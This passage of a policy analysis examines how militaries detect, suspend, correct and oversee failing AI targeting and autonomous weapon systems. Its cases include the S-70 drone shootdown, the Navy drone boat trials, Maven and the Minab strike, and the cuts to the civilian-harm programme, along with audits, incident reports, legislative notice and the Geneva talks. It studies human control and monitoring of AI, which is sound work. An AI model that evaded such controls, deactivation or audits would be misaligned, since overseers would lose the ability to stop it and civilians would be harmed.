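The fastest of these responses is to switch the system off, and the United States has promised to be able to do so. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which, "governable", commits it to building in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In 2023 the US government launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy with very similar wording, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Neither commitment is law, so a defence secretary can drop the principle without asking Congress, and a state can ignore the declaration without breaking a treaty. No outside inspector is responsible for testing whether the off switches work.

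Both commitments also depend on somebody noticing the unintended behaviour. This is easy if a drone flies the wrong way. But if Maven recommended the Minab school because of an outdated database entry, the system may have worked as its designers intended, and staff would have seen no reason to deactivate it.

Switching off a weapon can in practice mean shooting it down. On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth combat drone the size of a fighter jet, over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostyantynivka. Russia had apparently built only four prototypes of the drone. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that analysts thought Russia had most likely lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. The fighter's pilot may have tried to restore contact before firing. Neither Russia nor Ukraine commented officially.

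Unnamed defence ministry officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the escorting aircraft had shot it down for safety, according to Jennings in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. Photographs of the wreckage show what looks like part of a glide bomb, so this was probably a combat mission or at least a trial in combat. Safety is also an odd reason to destroy a drone some 15 to 20 kilometres behind enemy lines. A more likely motive was to keep it from Ukrainian engineers, who recovered large pieces anyway.

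It is unclear whether the drone's own software contributed. A Russian military blogger quoted in TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) hoped that a part had failed or that the drone's "brains went crazy", because the other possibility was that Ukraine had taken control of it. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) says only that the drone flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory.

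Whatever the cause, stopping the drone took a missile. A radio command to shut down is useless once the link has failed, which is when an operator is most likely to need it. TWZ describes having a fighter ready to shoot down a stray drone as a normal precaution, and notes that American forces did this several times in the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks. Engineers can also program a drone to return home or destroy itself if it loses contact, but that program may itself have failed. An escort makes sense for one of four prototypes, but it wouldn't make sense for the Molniya-2, a cheap drone that Russia has launched by the thousand.

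### Suspending or correcting it

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software for autonomous boats, after failed trials at sea. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reported the collision the following month. Weeks before the collision, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person familiar with both incidents blamed a mixture of software failings and human error.

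That decision was fairly easy because no battle depended on the boats. Suppose the drone model that mistook a drilling rig for a launcher picks a wrong target in 2 of every 100 attacks, and the unit's only alternative is artillery that harms civilians in 5 of every 100. If a commander grounds the drones, more civilians may die. This is the best argument for keeping a flawed weapon in use, but it requires knowing both error rates, and an army that seldom looks for its mistakes will underestimate them. If the drones' true rate is 8 in 100, the same reasoning favors grounding them. A commander can also restrict the drones instead, for example by forbidding attacks on single vehicles near farms.

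Removing a model can take months even when leaders want it gone. Pentagon staff were reportedly still using Claude months after the department decided to drop it over a contract dispute. If the department had decided to drop it because of a dangerous fault, staff would have had to choose between planning with a faulty model for months and suddenly planning without it.

Suppliers can sometimes correct software while customers keep using it, as Palantir did when it added checks to Maven after the Minab strike. Palantir was well placed to do this. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company employs several former senior military officials, some of whom work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. But because responsibility is divided between the software's supplier and the data's owner, each can correct its own part without admitting that it contributed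 to the deaths. Outsiders don't know how many errors the new checks miss.

### Kabul and the civilian-harm programme

The US military's most ambitious response to a mistaken strike followed a human error. On 29 August 2021, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children, after analysts mistook an aid worker's white Toyota for an Islamic State car. The Pentagon defended the strike for almost three weeks before admitting the mistake. It disciplined nobody, and by May 2023 the survivors had received help resettling in the United States but no other compensation.

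The strike did lead to a reform. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan for reducing civilian harm, and that August the Pentagon published one with 133 actions to be completed by September 2025. Specialists joined the regional commands to study how civilians lived in combat zones, and they sometimes argued against proposed strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress made a legal requirement, handled training and research.

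The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined the programme and found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of its eleven objectives. But fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

That February, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the prospect of cuts had already helped weaken the programme. The steering committee stopped meeting, many of the staff left or moved to other work, and funding ended for a shared data system that had been due to start in October 2025. An official at one command told the inspector general that they didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

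Top commanders had wanted to keep the civilian protection programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes a poll in early 2025 that offered them three options: cut the staff by 65 per cent, keep a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, the smallest of the three, and the other two rejected all the options. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's acting secretary, a civilian, disagreed, calling the programme redundant and recommending that Congress repeal the law behind it. That argument has some basis, because lawyers and targeting staff already had a duty to protect civilians, but they were also in place before the Kabul strike and did not prevent it.

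The total fell from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, a cut of nearly 90 per cent. The Intercept (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his team had shrunk from ten people to one. ProPublica puts the earlier number at 16 and reports that the team needed at least nine people to function. In an April 2026 letter to Hegseth, eleven senators complained that the cuts had also removed harm specialists from the teams that develop targets (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

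Central Command's warning came about a year before the Minab strike, but it doesn't prove that the cuts caused the strike. Reviews by the civilian-harm team had become routine but were never compulsory, and a review might not have caught the error. The cuts also affected what happens after a strike. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the retreat has left victims without repair or amends.

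In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. Before the cuts, all civilian protection work across the commands had cost about $80 million, so money was probably not the main obstacle.

### What Congress and the courts can compel

The programme's collapse shows that a law achieves little without enforcement. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the protection centre. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy and recommended a plan for meeting the legal requirements. The under secretary for policy saw no need for such a plan, and the recommendation was still unresolved when the report came out in May. According to an article on the legal website Just Security, the findings show that the Pentagon is breaking the law. The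 article also mentions the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general and doubts about the successor's independence.

At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly asked Cooper whether he would reinstate staff if investigators found an error in the targeting process, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Kelly's office. When Kelly asked about the Minab deaths, Cooper replied that the investigation was continuing. While it remains open, the investigation can delay both staffing decisions and publication of the findings.

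Congress may soon press the Pentagon harder. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Until then, the Democratic lawmakers who have asked about Minab can write letters and question witnesses, but they can't set the committees' agendas. A committee with a determined chair can subpoena documents and put conditions on the Pentagon's budget.

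American courts have mostly stayed out of targeting decisions. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, but in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it considered the decision to strike a political question that judges couldn't review. The same court was willing to hear Anthropic's challenge to being designated a supply chain risk, so a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon has a much better chance of a hearing than the owner of a building hit by mistake.

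### How long the responses took

Five cases from 2026 and earlier in the decade had very different timelines. Days are counted from the event. The Medicare breach is included because it is the best-documented civilian case.

| Case | Failure noticed | Owner identified | Cause | First known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, August 2021 | By residents at once; Pentagon admission on day 19 | Same day | Misread intelligence | Order for a reform plan on day 151 |
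| S-70, October 2024 | During the flight | Same day | No official account | Shot down on the same flight |
| Navy drone boats, July 2025 | At once | At once | Software and human error, according to an insider | Contract paused within weeks |
| Minab, February 2026 | By some Pentagon staff within hours | Missile identified by outsiders on day 8 | Insiders' account in September; no official report by day 280 | New checks in Maven, date not public |
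| Medicare portal, June 2026 | By OpenAI, by day 54 | When OpenAI found it | Disputed or unclear | Agency warned on day 83 |

In all of the military cases, it quickly became clear whose system was involved. The owners reacted quickly when the failure threatened their own people or secrets, and much more slowly when the victims were foreign civilians. Five cases that happened to become public are too few to prove a general rule. Fast discovery also doesn't guarantee fast correction. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft ten days after another battery had done the same.

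Delay matters more as strikes become more frequent. Maven had a part in about 340 strikes a day during the Iran war. Suppose a fault adds one wrong target to every 200. At that rate, the army will have made one or two wrong strikes if it corrects the fault after a day, about 19 if it waits until day 11, when news of the preliminary finding on Minab came out, and about 65 if the fault lasts the whole 38-day campaign. The first day alone had more than 1,000 targets, so the fault would have produced about five wrong strikes that day. Almost no inquiry could be quick enough to prevent those, so only checks made before the strikes would have helped.

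An officer's approval is supposed to be such a check, but the operator who had forty seconds to look at the drilling rig approved the strike. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The military case for secrecy

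Armed forces have good reasons not to publish everything they learn about a failure. If an army announces that its model mistakes drilling rigs for rocket launchers, the enemy can park old rigs in fields and let the army waste its drones on them. If the army then announces that it has retrained the model to ignore rigs, the enemy can disguise its launchers as rigs. If it announces that it has suspended a weapon, the enemy learns that the weapon is out of action. Russia risked a modern fighter over Ukrainian air defences to destroy the S-70, which suggests that armies think an opponent can learn a lot from a single machine.

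Secrecy can also make internal reports more honest, because a sergeant who has approved a bad strike is more likely to describe exactly what happened if the account won't appear in a newspaper or a court file. An army that publishes its errors may also look worse than a rival that publishes none.

These arguments for secrecy are strong for technical details and weapons still in use, but weaker for facts the enemy already knows. Iran knew on the first day that a missile had hit the school in Minab, so the Pentagon's silence mainly kept information from Americans and the families. They also don't justify withholding the file from a legislator or auditor with a security clearance, unless the army expects them to leak it.

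### Mandatory incident reports and independent audits

An incident-reporting rule would require units to report AI failures, including those caught before anyone was hurt. After the Medicare breach, Australia announced plans to require reports from AI companies. Military aviation offers a closer precedent. After a serious crash, the American armed forces can hold a safety investigation in which witnesses speak confidentially, while a separate inquiry deals with blame. A similar system for targeting software could warn every unit that a model confuses rigs with launchers without naming the operator who trusted it.

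A rule requiring units to report incidents would have to define an incident. Counting every wrong label would produce thousands of reports that nobody reads, while counting only confirmed civilian deaths would let an army avoid reporting by not confirming any. Commanders may also worry that reports will make them legally liable by showing that they knew about a problem. A workable rule could require a short report whenever there is a credible allegation of harm or an operator overrules the software on a serious matter, and let the cause be investigated later. It wouldn't catch mistakes that the unit never notices.

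Independent auditors could rerun a model on saved images from a new theatre, count its errors and check how long officers spend on approvals. They would need to repeat the audit, because a new model version or different terrain can make the results obsolete. Access is the larger problem. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body to monitor for loss of control of AI, independent of AI companies and of any single country. It would work mainly from open sources and reach closed data through national AI safety institutes. That could work for commercial AI, but open sources contain little about classified military networks, and no treaty gives inspectors the right to examine military software as nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors can examine certain sites.

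Technology might eventually make access less risky. Scher and Thiergart, writing about agreements on AI development, describe secure hardware that would run only test programs approved by both sides, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. They have doubts about chip security and caution that the science of testing models is still immature. They have more confidence in interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new hardware.

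Auditors with security clearances inside each country are the more realistic option for now. The Pentagon's inspector general had enough access to establish in detail what had happened to the civilian-harm programme, but couldn't make the department restore it. An auditor of targeting systems would need the power to suspend a model, or at least to send its findings straight to someone who could.

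### Notice to legislatures

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would confirm that officials had reviewed the authorisation and weighed the likely harm, and would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. Because a written summary is easy to fake, the committee could question the reviewers in a closed session.

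A comparison of oversight bodies in six democracies found that only the two American congressional intelligence committees might be legally able to receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude current operations. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australia's can't review particular operations at all, whether past, current or planned. Canada's rule is more promising. A minister can block a review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

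The secrecy objection is weaker in the United States, where the defence secretary must already give the congressional defence committees written notice of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours. Most of these are attempts to kill or capture particular people. A separate law sets the same deadline for sensitive military cyber operations, on top of a quarterly briefing. If the committees can keep these notices secret, they can probably do the same with a notice about faulty software.

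A notice sent at authorisation, however, would arrive before anything had gone wrong, so governments would need to send a second one to cover failures. They could delay it indefinitely by never formally concluding that a failure had occurred. Malik and colleagues recognise a similar loophole in their own scheme and would close it by making the authorisation trigger the duty to notify, since authorisation has to happen. For a failure, the trigger could be a credible allegation of harm. In the Minab case, that would have come in the first days of March.

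It is uncertain whether legislators would use the information. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which a legislature looks for problems, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for complaints. Legislators tend to prefer alarms because patrols take more work and bring fewer rewards. A dated notice might act as an alarm, but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this with classified oversight.

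### An incidents agreement between militaries

Rival armed forces have sometimes agreed on how to handle dangerous encounters without agreeing to limit their weapons. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies agreed to keep their distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. They also exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés, and officers met every year to review complaints.

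In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Militaries could agree on how an uncrewed aircraft should behave near other forces, warn each other when one goes astray, and exchange evidence afterwards. Belarus gave Poland such a warning in September 2025, when Russian drones were heading for the border.

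An agreed procedure that also required Russia to hand over the drones' planned routes and navigation logs might have helped to show whether that warning was honest. Even a refusal would have been informative. But a navy can't inspect another navy's software the way it can watch its ships manoeuvre. A state could also use the procedure to pass off a deliberate probe as a malfunction.

The agreement would be most useful between countries that aren't at war and want to stay that way. It would not have helped the school in Minab or the drilling crew, because enemies at war are unlikely to exchange fault reports. It is still worth trying for accidents near a tense border, because it doesn't require defining an autonomous weapon and reveals relatively little about how one works.

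### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed before the review conference of November 2026 on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

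Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the conference to open formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

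On 21 November, the delegates reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

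The compromise is progress because the group can now draft rules, but the states that opposed a binding treaty can still block one in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty.

Even a binding treaty might not cover many of the failures that investigators have studied most closely. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so a strike that a person approved on a bad recommendation from software such as Maven would probably fall outside the treaty.
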